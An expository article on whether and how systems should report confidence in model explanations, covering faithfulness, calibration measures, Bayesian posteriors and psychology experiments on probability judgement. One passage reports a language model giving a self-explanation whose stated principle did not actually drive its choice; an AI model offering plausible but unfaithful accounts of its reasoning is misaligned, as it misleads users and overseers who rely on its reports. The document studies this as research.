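# Reporting Confidence in Model Explanations: What Can Be Estimated and What People Understand

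## Two kinds of confidence an explanation can report

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A modern model computes its output from an input using millions or billions of learned numbers, and looking at those numbers rarely shows why a loan application failed or a scan looked suspicious. Researchers therefore build methods that produce explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand.

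Some systems put a number next to an explanation, such as "90% confident". The number can mean the probability that the model's prediction is correct or the probability that the explanation describes the model accurately. Whether a system should show either probability depends on whether anyone can estimate it accurately and on what people do with it.

The most common form of explanation in the research that Nauta and colleagues reviewed is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, a feature attribution might give age a score of +0.3, chest pain +0.2 and normal blood pressure −0.1. Another form is the self-explanation, a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. For the same patient, a language model might write that age and chest pain point to heart disease.

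A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. An activation explanation describes these activations in words, and engineers can train a second model to produce it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to hint at the word "tree" without writing it. A second model, called an activation oracle, received the first model's activations and named the word. Across twenty such models, each with its own secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that uses a model's internals. With accuracy this low, someone who gets a single answer from the oracle has good reason to want a confidence attached to it.

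### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it seems reasonable to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can convince people regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was correct.

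An explanation can seem unreasonable and still accurately describe the model. Nauta and colleagues cite a model that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks silly, but it correctly shows what this bad model relies on. An explanation can also sound reasonable and be wrong about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle did not decide the answer, because it would have kept the car going straight in both cases.

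Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange-looking explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that people cannot tell which by visual inspection.

Faithfulness is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs, as a faithful one should. For example, if the model gives different answers for two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. They had five other models predict the behaviour of 18 language models on such near-identical cases, first without the self-explanation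 and then with it. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and a perfect score.

Explanations of activations need a different proxy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns the activations of Claude models into text. For a rhyming couplet, the text showed that Claude had planned the final word, "rabbit", before reaching it. Anthropic could not check these texts directly, so it scored each one by how well another copy of the model could rebuild the original activations from the text alone.

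To say that an explanation is "60% likely to be faithful", we need an event that either happens or doesn't, usually that the explanation passes some proxy test. An average such as the 11% to 37% above describes a whole set of explanations, so it doesn't supply such an event. Mayne and colleagues also use a yes-or-no criterion. They call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five guessers to the wrong prediction, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. But any flaw in a test also affects the confidence estimates based on it. Many tests involve deleting the words that an explanation picks out and checking whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that a language model may still predict a text's sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, and that altered inputs can themselves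 cause odd behaviour.

### One patient, two numbers

Suppose a model examines a patient's record and predicts heart disease. Its prediction confidence is 90%, meaning that 90 of every 100 predictions like this one are correct. An accompanying explanation names age and chest pain as the deciding factors. The explanation confidence is 60%, meaning that 60 of every 100 explanations like this one are faithful.

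Neither number can substitute for the other. The model may well be right about the patient for reasons that the explanation leaves out. It may also be wrong while the explanation faithfully describes its bad reasoning, a possibility that Herrewijnen and colleagues stress.

The two numbers also don't determine how often the prediction and the explanation are both right. Among a hundred such patients, ten have a wrong prediction and forty have an unfaithful explanation. If no patient has both faults, fifty have one fault and fifty have none. If all ten wrong predictions also come with unfaithful explanations, forty patients have at least one fault and sixty have none. So the chance that both are right is between 50% and 60%. If the two faults are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. In general, for two probabilities p and q, the chance of both is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative)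 and at most the smaller of p and q.

| Out of 100 patients | Faults never coincide | Faults unrelated | Faults coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right, explanation faithful | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Prediction right, explanation unfaithful | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Prediction wrong, explanation faithful | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction wrong, explanation unfaithful | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The range for "both right" is narrow, but the number of wrong predictions that come with a faithful explanation runs from all ten in the first column to none in the last. A faithful explanation gives a doctor some chance of spotting the bad reasoning behind a wrong prediction. A doctor who knows only "90%" and "60%" cannot tell which column applies.

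The evidence on which column is closest to reality is mixed. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which studies tabular data, reports strong correlations between a model's uncertainty and both the stability and the faithfulness of its explanations, which would put real systems towards the right of the table. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs of SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, on the same trained model. Explanations generally varied more for close calls, where the model's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, than for near-certain predictions. Yet some near-certain predictions had feature rankings that differed between runs about as much as random rankings would, and on one dataset several types of model gave less stable explanations for near-certain predictions than for close calls. A stable explanation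 can still be unfaithful, since a method can repeat the same mistake every time. But when two runs rank the features in contradictory orders, at least one ranking must be wrong. Because this can happen even when the model is nearly certain, high prediction confidence is at best a weak guide to whether an explanation should be believed.

An explanation can also include a third sort of probability as part of its content. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan with the explanation that most such applicants fail to repay. "Most" describes the group of applicants, not the model's confidence about this particular one, which may draw on many other facts. It also doesn't show whether the model used that statistic at all. If the model actually based the refusal on the applicant's postcode, the explanation would be unfaithful even if the statistic were accurate.

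### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways. It is calibrated if stated confidence matches frequency, so that claims given 80% are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if it gives higher values to right claims than to wrong ones. Both properties apply to prediction confidence, where "right" means the prediction is correct, and to explanation confidence, where it means the explanation is faithful.

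The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025) gives the standard recipe. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, commonly ten of equal width, and sort the claims into them by stated confidence. In each bin m, compare the share of claims that are right, acc(m), with the average stated confidence, conf(m). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims n(m) that it holds out of the total N:

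ECE = Σ (n(m) / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|, summed over bins m = 1 to M

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right claim scores higher than every wrong one.

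Suppose six of ten explanations are faithful, and a system gives all ten a confidence of 60%. All ten fall in a single bin, where the average confidence and the share of faithful explanations are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. But the scores are useless for telling the faithful explanations from the rest, because every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

| Confidence given to ten explanations, six of them faithful | ECE | AUROC |
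|---|---|---|
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% to the six faithful ones, 85% to the four unfaithful ones | 0.37 | 1 |
| 80% to five (four of them faithful), 40% to the other five (two faithful) | 0 | 0.71 |

The second row has the opposite problem from the first. Its scores are far too high for the unfaithful explanations, but they rank the explanations perfectly, and as *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) observes, wrong scores in the right order still earn a high AUROC. Only the third row's scores are both accurate on average and somewhat useful for identifying the good explanations.

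Another weakness of ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can make it jump. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) demonstrates this with a predictor that always answers one half. The same happens with the ten explanations if the six faithful ones move from 60% to 60.1% and the four unfaithful ones to 59.9%. The two groups then fall into different bins, and the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.48, though no reader would notice the difference between the scores.

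Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, report both measures for the reason in the first row: a method can get a low ECE by always giving a number close to its overall accuracy. Which measure matters more depends on the use. An auditor who checks the most confident explanations first needs discrimination, while a doctor who reads "60%" as a probability and acts on it needs calibration as well. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given enough cases with known answers, engineers can rescale a score until it matches the observed frequencies, but rescaling, as Torrielli and colleagues note, cannot change the order of the scores. For explanation confidence, even this repair is limited, because the known answers have to come from one of the imperfect tests of faithfulness.

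### Confidence in the 2022 review

Earlier work has already distinguished between the two kinds of confidence. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020, and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model. They drew on the conceptual literature to list twelve properties of a good explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. Correctness is their word for faithfulness, and coherence covers plausibility.

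Under "confidence" they asked whether an explanation includes probability information and whether that information is accurate. They distinguished the confidence of the model's prediction from the likelihood that the explanation is true. They noted that opinions differ on the second, citing the computer scientist Tim Miller's argument that probabilities may not work well in explanations because people estimate them badly.

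Only two of the 361 papers explicitly evaluated their confidence information. Schwab and Karlen built a feature-attribution method with uncertainty estimates and checked whether the estimates tracked how much the model's output changed when they masked features. Ghalwash and colleagues, working on time-series classification, compared uncertainty thresholds with the model's accuracy. Going by these descriptions, the second test was about confidence in the prediction, so only the first would have tested confidence in the explanation itself.

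The count probably misses some work, because the search covered only titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpret" and the reviewers did not read appendices. It also predates today's language models. Later frameworks differ on whether to include confidence. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, listed the certainty of the model and the certainty of the explanation method as separate properties, and kept both although they noted that there were no proven ways to compute them yet. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and settled on seven desirable qualities, which do not include confidence. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) describes work on the uncertainty of explanations as its own research direction, separate from work that uses a model's uncertainty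 to explain its behaviour. Torrielli and colleagues published the first study of confidence for activation oracles that same year.

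## Arguments for and against stating how likely an explanation is

In everyday speech, the likelihood of an explanation is the chance that it is right, but statisticians use the word for the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is right. One can be high when the other is low, so anyone reporting how likely an explanation is has to say which they mean.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

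Suppose a hospital's model marks a healthy patient's scan as diseased, and a technician wants to know why. Only two scan faults cause the model's false alarms, and they never occur together. Explanation A is a faint mark from the scanner, which appears on 1% of healthy patients' scans and sets off a false alarm 90% of the time. Explanation B is slight blur, which affects 10% of healthy patients' scans and sets off a false alarm 30% of the time.

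The 1% and 10% are prior probabilities: how common each fault is before anyone considers the alarm. The 90% and 30% are likelihoods in the statistician's sense. The posterior is the probability of each explanation once the alarm has happened. Bayes' theorem gives it for an explanation X and evidence E:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / P(E)

Counting scans gives the same answer.

| | A: scanner mark | B: blur |
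|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Scans with the fault, per 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms from the fault, per 1,000 | 9 | 30 |
| Posterior | 9/39, or 23% | 30/39, or 77% |

The mark fits the evidence three times as well as blur does, but blur is still more than three times as probable as the mark. Confidence in an explanation is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the evidence, so the figure to report for blur is 77%.

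That figure depends on the list of rival explanations being complete. If unknown faults caused another 39 false alarms per 1,000 scans, blur would account for 30 out of 78, or 38%, even though its prior and likelihood would be unchanged.

Well before the current wave of explainable AI, researchers disagreed about which of these quantities makes an explanation good. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) compares the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who ranks explanations by how much they raise the probability of the thing to be explained, with Judea Pearl and other AI researchers, who rank them by their posterior probability. The paper measures Gärdenfors's "explanatory power" as the ratio P(E | X) / P(E), which is about 23 for the scanner mark and 7.7 for blur. Multiplying this ratio by an explanation's prior probability gives its posterior.

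Chajewska and Halpern illustrate the conflict between an explanation's probability and its explanatory power with a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine land heads nine times out of ten, and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The explanation with the highest posterior probability, about 92%, is that the coin was one of the ninety-nine. But those coins rarely land tails, and the result lowered the probability of having drawn one from 99%. The coin biased towards tails would explain the result far better, though it probably wasn't the one drawn. Chajewska and Halpern would report explanatory power and prior probability as two separate numbers. They count one explanation as better than another only if it does at least as well on both, and otherwise leave the choice to the user.

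Posteriors also depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. In an example that Chajewska and Halpern take from Pearl, a patient has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease. Someone could split "healthy" into eight cases, one for each of eight equally likely holidays the patient might take next year. Each case would then have a probability of 10%, and the fatal disease would become the most probable explanation of the symptoms. A related problem affects explanations of models. "The model relied on age" can never be less probable than "the model relied on age and chest pain", because the second claim includes the first. A system that picked the explanation with the highest posterior would therefore tend to choose vague ones.

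### The likeliest and the loveliest explanation

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. His example of a likely but unlovely explanation is that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power", which is almost certainly true but tells us almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can be lovely but very unlikely, since it would tie together many puzzling facts if it were true.

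Loveliness is different from statistical likelihood. Anything with the power to cause sleep will tend to cause sleep, so the opium explanation has both a high likelihood and a high posterior, and neither number is enough to identify what is wrong with it. Lipton also thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. If he was right, a lovely explanation of a model's behaviour will tend to persuade people whether or not it is faithful, so a separate indication of how probable it is would be somewhat useful to them.

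Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, add causation to try to capture more of what makes an explanation good. They define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that a person does not know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the thing to be explained in every situation the person considers possible. Many ordinary explanations don't meet this definition, so they also define partial explanations and give each a "goodness", defined as the probability that the fact was a cause, given that it is true.

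Their example, borrowed from Gärdenfors, is a woman named Victoria who has a tan. She may have gone to the Canary Islands, a tanning salon, or both. If she went to the islands, there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, so the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. In the other 10% of cases, it was cloudy on the islands and she got her tan at the salon.

Goodness assumes that Victoria went on the trip, but the probability that the trip explains her tan also depends on whether she went. If the chance that she went is 50% and the goodness is 0.9, that probability is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. With explanations of AI models, the facts are usually known, such as that the patient is 71. The doubt is over whether age caused the prediction, and Halpern and Pearl's more general definition allows for such uncertainty about the causal mechanism.

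Halpern and Pearl also refine explanatory power, defining it as the probability, judged before anyone knew of the event, that the fact would cause it. Oxygen scores very low as an explanation of a forest fire, though its presence is nearly certain, while an arsonist's dropped match scores high. A falling barometer has no power to explain rain, however often the two occur together. More specific explanations tend to have more explanatory power but a lower probability, and Halpern and Pearl say they have no obvious way to resolve this tension. A single percentage next to an explanation can therefore show at most how probable the explanation is, not how good it is overall.

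### A posterior for a game-playing agent

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) computed such a probability for explanations of an agent's plans. One of their tests used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and a user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The explanation is that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on its left.

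The agent's model of the game does not contain this rule in words, so the method has to infer it. The user supplies concepts such as "skull on the left", and the researchers train a classifier to detect each one. The method then samples situations in which moving left works. Any concept the move requires must be present in all of them, while an unrelated concept will be present about as often as it is in the game generally.

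The textbook Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, sets out the calculation. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a requirement, and b the share of all situations in which the concept is present. If the classifiers are perfect, each new situation in which the move works and the concept is present changes p to

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

For a concept that is present half the time, p rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one such situation and to 0.999 after ten. For a concept that is present 99% of the time, p rises from 0.5 to only 0.53 after ten, because the concept would nearly always have been present anyway. In the experiments, the classifiers were right over 99% of the time, and the method also adjusts for their errors.

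The method found the correct explanation in every test, but in one test it gave that explanation a probability of only 0.511. The concept was very common, so its presence was weak evidence. Yet the method had rejected every other concept after about 100 samples. If the list of concepts had been certain to include the true requirement, the remaining concept would have been the right one. The same samples can therefore justify 51% or near certainty, depending on whether one assumes that the list is complete. Blur's 77% in the hospital depended on the same assumption.

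Sreedharan and colleagues propose using the probability as a filter, so that the system gives only explanations that score above a threshold. They tested a handful of cases, and the top-ranked explanation was right in all of them, so the tests cannot show whether explanations that score 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Their experiments with students tested whether people preferred these explanations to a plainer alternative and whether the explanations helped people play a puzzle game, but not what happens when a user sees the probability.

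### Miller's case against probabilities

The best-known argument against putting probabilities in explanations comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which draws on over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that "probabilities probably don't matter". Miller qualifies this by saying that truth and likelihood are important, but that referring to probabilities is less effective than referring to causes, and that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person.

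Miller separates the use of probability within an explanation from the probability that the explanation is true, and thinks that both matter less than one might expect. On the use of probability, he argues that people want causes. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason why she did would be better still. He takes a similar example from John and Susan Josephson, in which someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Somebody painted it red" answers the question, but "all the balls in the bag are red" doesn't. The second answer would be a good one if the question were why a red ball came out of the bag.

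Miller uses an example from the psychologist Denis Hilton to show that a less certain cause can be the better explanation. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and "because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The oxygen was certainly there and the explosion needed it, while the seals, in Hilton's example, are only a likely cause. But oxygen is present at every launch, and the listener already knows that, so mentioning it tells them nothing new. Faulty seals are unusual and would distinguish this launch from the ones that went well. Miller also cites the psychologist John McClure, who found that people tend to judge explanations by their usefulness and relevance instead of their probability.

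Miller discusses errors people make about probability mainly to show that they choose and evaluate explanations on other grounds. His examples include the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone, and biases that lead people to discount probability. He doesn't conclude from these errors that systems should leave out probabilities. One experiment he describes suggests the opposite, since people's preference for simple but improbable explanations weakened when the researchers told them the relevant probability outright.

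### Whether the conclusion follows

None of Miller's premises alone shows that a system should not report explanation confidence. The preference for causes is about what an explanation should contain, so it is a good reason for a bank not to justify a refusal by saying that most similar applicants default. But "the model refused you because of your postcode, and this explanation is 60% likely to be right" includes a cause, and the 60% describes the explanation without replacing any part of it.

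Even within an explanation, statistics are sometimes the right way to explain a model. Chajewska and Halpern distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass doesn't explain why it rained, but it can explain why somebody believes it rained. A model's prediction is like a belief in this respect, and a correlation in the training data can be a real cause of it. In Miller's own imaginary dialogue, when an image classifier is asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider".

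Hilton's example shows that a system shouldn't choose explanations by probability alone. A high probability doesn't make an explanation good, since "oxygen, 100%" would be true but useless. But this is no reason to hide the probability of the explanation the system has chosen. An investigator's confidence that the seals were to blame matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to redesign them.

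If people mostly ignore probability when they judge explanations, a reported number might have little effect. It might also distract from more important information. Miller describes research in which irrelevant details weakened the influence of relevant ones. But people who ignore a probability they would have to work out themselves may still use one they are given. The claim that people estimate probabilities badly favours reporting, because people who are given a number don't have to rely on their own estimates. A different claim, that people misread the probabilities they are given, would count against reporting.

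Miller's argument is limited by his assumption that an AI system explaining its own decision is "certain of the causes of its decisions" and so does not have to infer them. If that were true, explanation confidence would always be 100% and there would be nothing to report. It may be roughly true of a program that follows explicit rules, but feature attributions, self-explanations and activation explanations can all be wrong about the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller recommends giving systems a separate, simpler model of their own decision-making to use for explanation, and accepts that it may be only an approximation. An explanation based on an approximation can be wrong, so there is again a question of how likely it is to be right.

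His paper also supports an argument for reporting. Hilton holds that explanations should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which include not saying things without sufficient evidence. A system breaks this rule if it states as fact an explanation that is only 60% likely to be true. Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win a user's trust. But he acknowledges that the user has a different interest, which is to understand the decision. Users who receive explanations designed to convince them have more reason to want to know how likely those explanations are to be true.

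The objection in his paper that could be the strongest against reporting is that precise probabilities are not always available, for which he cites the AI researcher David Leake. If nobody can estimate explanation confidence with reasonable accuracy, a system should not display it. Only tests of particular methods can show whether such estimates are possible.

### What a decision-maker needs, and what a misreading can cost

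The main reply to Miller is that people use explanations to decide what to do, and for this they need to know how likely an explanation is to be right, even if the number adds nothing to their understanding. For example, the technician with the false alarm can erase a scanner mark in one minute or rescan the patient to remove blur in ten. Each remedy works only if its fault is the cause, and the technician will try them in turn until the alarm goes away. Erasing first takes 1 minute, plus another 10 if the cause is blur, which has a probability of 77%, so it takes 8.7 minutes on average. Rescanning first takes 10 minutes plus a 23% chance of 1 more, or about 10.2 on average. The technician should therefore begin with the less probable explanation. If the mark's posterior were below 1 in 11, or about 9%, it would be quicker to rescan first. The technician can't work out which order is quicker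 from knowing only that blur is the more probable cause, or from knowing which explanation is lovelier.

The counterargument is that this works only if the technician reads the number correctly. Suppose the screen shows "scanner mark, 90%", meaning that such marks set off false alarms 90% of the time. The technician could easily take this as a 90% chance that the mark caused the false alarm, when the true chance is 23%. A hospital that acted on the misreading might clean all its scanners and still have 30 of every 39 false alarms. A reader could also mistake the number for the model's confidence in its prediction, or not realise that "blur, 77%" assumes that no third fault exists. In each case the number might do more harm than an explanation without one, because the mistaken belief would seem to be based on a measurement.

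But leaving the number out doesn't remove the risk, because a plain statement also conveys confidence. Miller reports work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues on how people phrase explanations. When a speaker says "the key is in the house", listeners infer that the speaker believes it, even without "I think". If a system outputs only "the model relied on blur", readers may treat that explanation as settled, whether its probability of being correct is 77% or 30%.

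The threshold that Sreedharan and colleagues propose would hide the weakest explanations without showing users a number. But a threshold of 0.6 would also have hidden the correct explanation that scored 0.511. The right threshold also depends on what the user has at stake. It makes sense for the technician to act on an explanation with a 23% chance of being right, because trying it takes only a minute. An auditor who is about to accuse a bank of discriminating by postcode should want a much higher probability. A displayed number could suit both users better than any single threshold, if it is accurate and they both understand what it means.

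## Experiments on how people judge the probability of explanations

Stating the probability of an explanation is most useful if people judge it badly on their own and understand the number when they see it. Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly with short stories about people and illnesses. People often misjudge the probability without help, and so do experts. The evidence on stated probabilities is more mixed, because their effect depends on which probability people see and how much work they still have to do with it.

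### Detail that makes an explanation seem more probable

Two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken single woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

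Tversky and Kahneman think people judge probability by resemblance. Linda's description fits a feminist better than a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly judged that she was no more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital physicians clinical problems, including one about a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. When both options were on the list, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis". Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. On the Linda problem, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error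 when the two statements were part of a list of eight. In a plainer version, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it.

Misunderstood wording can't fully explain these errors. Someone might read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", but 60 of the 62 physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about this said they had not. Some psychologists also object that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "easy to imagine" in ordinary speech, so the answers broke no rule of probability. A betting game in the same paper avoids the word. Students imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can only make it rarer. Of the 125 students who played for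 real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had more green in it.

The added detail can also be a motive. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction, and had 171 students rank the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by probability. For half of the students, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. For the other half, the list said he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. Each student saw only one version, which is closer to practice, where people usually meet one explanation at a time. Professional forecasters also gave a higher probability to the more detailed event. One group put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the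 following year at 0.14% on average. Another group, asked about the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, said 0.47%.

People have a sensible reason to like detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an unsure speaker has to weigh how informative a statement would be against the chance that it is true. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%", though the wider range is more likely to prove right. They doubt that this trade-off fully accounts for the fallacy, since people also made the error in bets and numerical estimates. Still, the trade-off means that a language model's detailed self-explanation can be useful even if it is less probable than it sounds.

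The way a question is asked also matters. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. Asking first what percentage of the men were over 55 reduced the share making this error to 31%, and asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25%. With both changes, 11% made the error.

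### Judging the outcome instead of the explanation

In 1984, Leddo, Abelson and Gross extended the conjunction fallacy to explanations of why something had happened. *Heuristics Used in Reasoning with Multiple Causes and Effects* (Ahn and Nosek, 1998) describes a story from the 1984 study in which John decides to go to Dartmouth. Participants rated how likely different explanations for his decision were. Some explanations gave one reason, such as that John wanted a prestigious college or that Dartmouth taught his subject well, and others gave two. Participants tended to rate the pairs as more likely than the single reasons.

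One possible cause is that people judge how likely the decision would be if both reasons were true, P(decision | reasons), rather than how likely the two reasons are given the decision, P(reasons | decision), as they should. Two reasons for choosing Dartmouth do make the choice more likely than one, so people who are judging P(decision | reasons) commit no fallacy when they rate two reasons above one.

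Leddo and colleagues rejected this account. They argued that if people were reasoning in that direction, a pair of reasons should always be rated higher than either reason alone, but some pairs in their data were not. Ahn and Nosek reply that two reasons may not form a coherent story, in which case the pair would not seem compelling in either direction.

Ahn and Nosek ran two experiments that used the same events as causes and as effects. In one version, cold parents and poor health both make a baby cry. In another, the baby's crying makes the parents cold and damages its health. The conjunction fallacy was much weaker when people predicted effects from causes than when they inferred causes from effects. Ahn and Nosek conclude that people find it easier to think forwards in time, and that they turn a question about causes into one about outcomes.

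If Ahn and Nosek are right, people who judge an explanation tend to use its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true) when they need its posterior (the probability that the explanation is true given the evidence). This leaves out the prior, or base rate, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Ahn and Nosek cite a case from David Eddy's work in 1982. Eddy told physicians that a woman with breast cancer has a 79.2% chance of a positive X-ray, and asked for the chance that a woman with a positive X-ray has cancer. Only 1% of the women have cancer, so out of 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it. The right answer is 7.7%, but 95 of 100 physicians said about 75%.

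These physicians were given a correct number and still went wrong, so a system can mislead experts by showing an accurate probability. The number in Eddy's problem was a likelihood, which the physicians had to combine with a base rate. The hospital technician would make the same mistake by reading a likelihood shown as "scanner mark, 90%" as the chance that a mark caused the false alarm. The result is a strong reason not to print likelihoods next to explanations, but much weaker evidence against printing the posterior, which needs no further calculation.

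### Simple explanations and their probability

Other experiments found the opposite preference, for explanations with fewer parts. In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman named Cheryl who had been tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant, which accounted for all three facts. The alternative was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus, each accounting for one fact. People rated pregnancy as both the better explanation and the more probable one.

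They may simply have been right about the probabilities. If each of the four conditions had an independent 10% chance, pregnancy would be a hundred times as probable as having all three of the others. To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo (2007, *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*) told students how common each disease was among the 750 aliens on an invented planet.

In one experiment, students read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases always cause one symptom each. Of the students who were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In the next experiment, 144 students learned how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the other two ranged from rare to very common. Students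 had to multiply to estimate how many aliens had both of the other diseases. For example, if 250 of 750 aliens have one and 220 have the other, and the diseases are independent, about 250 × 220 / 750, or 73, have both. The pair is then more probable than the single disease, by about three to two.

In a further experiment, 108 students viewed screens of aliens, some with visible signs of a disease, and had to learn the frequencies from these cases because none were given in writing.

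| Odds of one disease against two | Chance that it is the one disease, if only these two explanations are possible | Chose the one disease after reading the frequencies | Chose it after watching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students took the frequencies into account but still gave the simple explanation a large advantage. Lombrozo estimates that those who read the frequencies behaved as if they had initially considered the single disease about four times as probable as the pair. When the frequencies made the single disease half as probable as the pair, multiplying the odds of 1 to 2 by four gives 4 to 2, or 67%, which is exactly the share who chose it. The estimate treats the share of a group that chose an answer as one person's degree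 of belief. A student who simply wanted the more probable explanation would have chosen the pair in every row below the first.

Lombrozo had asked which explanation was most satisfying, so preferring the simpler one wasn't necessarily an error. In a final experiment, she therefore showed some students the 2-to-3 odds and asked them to pick the most likely explanation. Of these students, 46% still chose the single disease, which was the wrong answer to this question.

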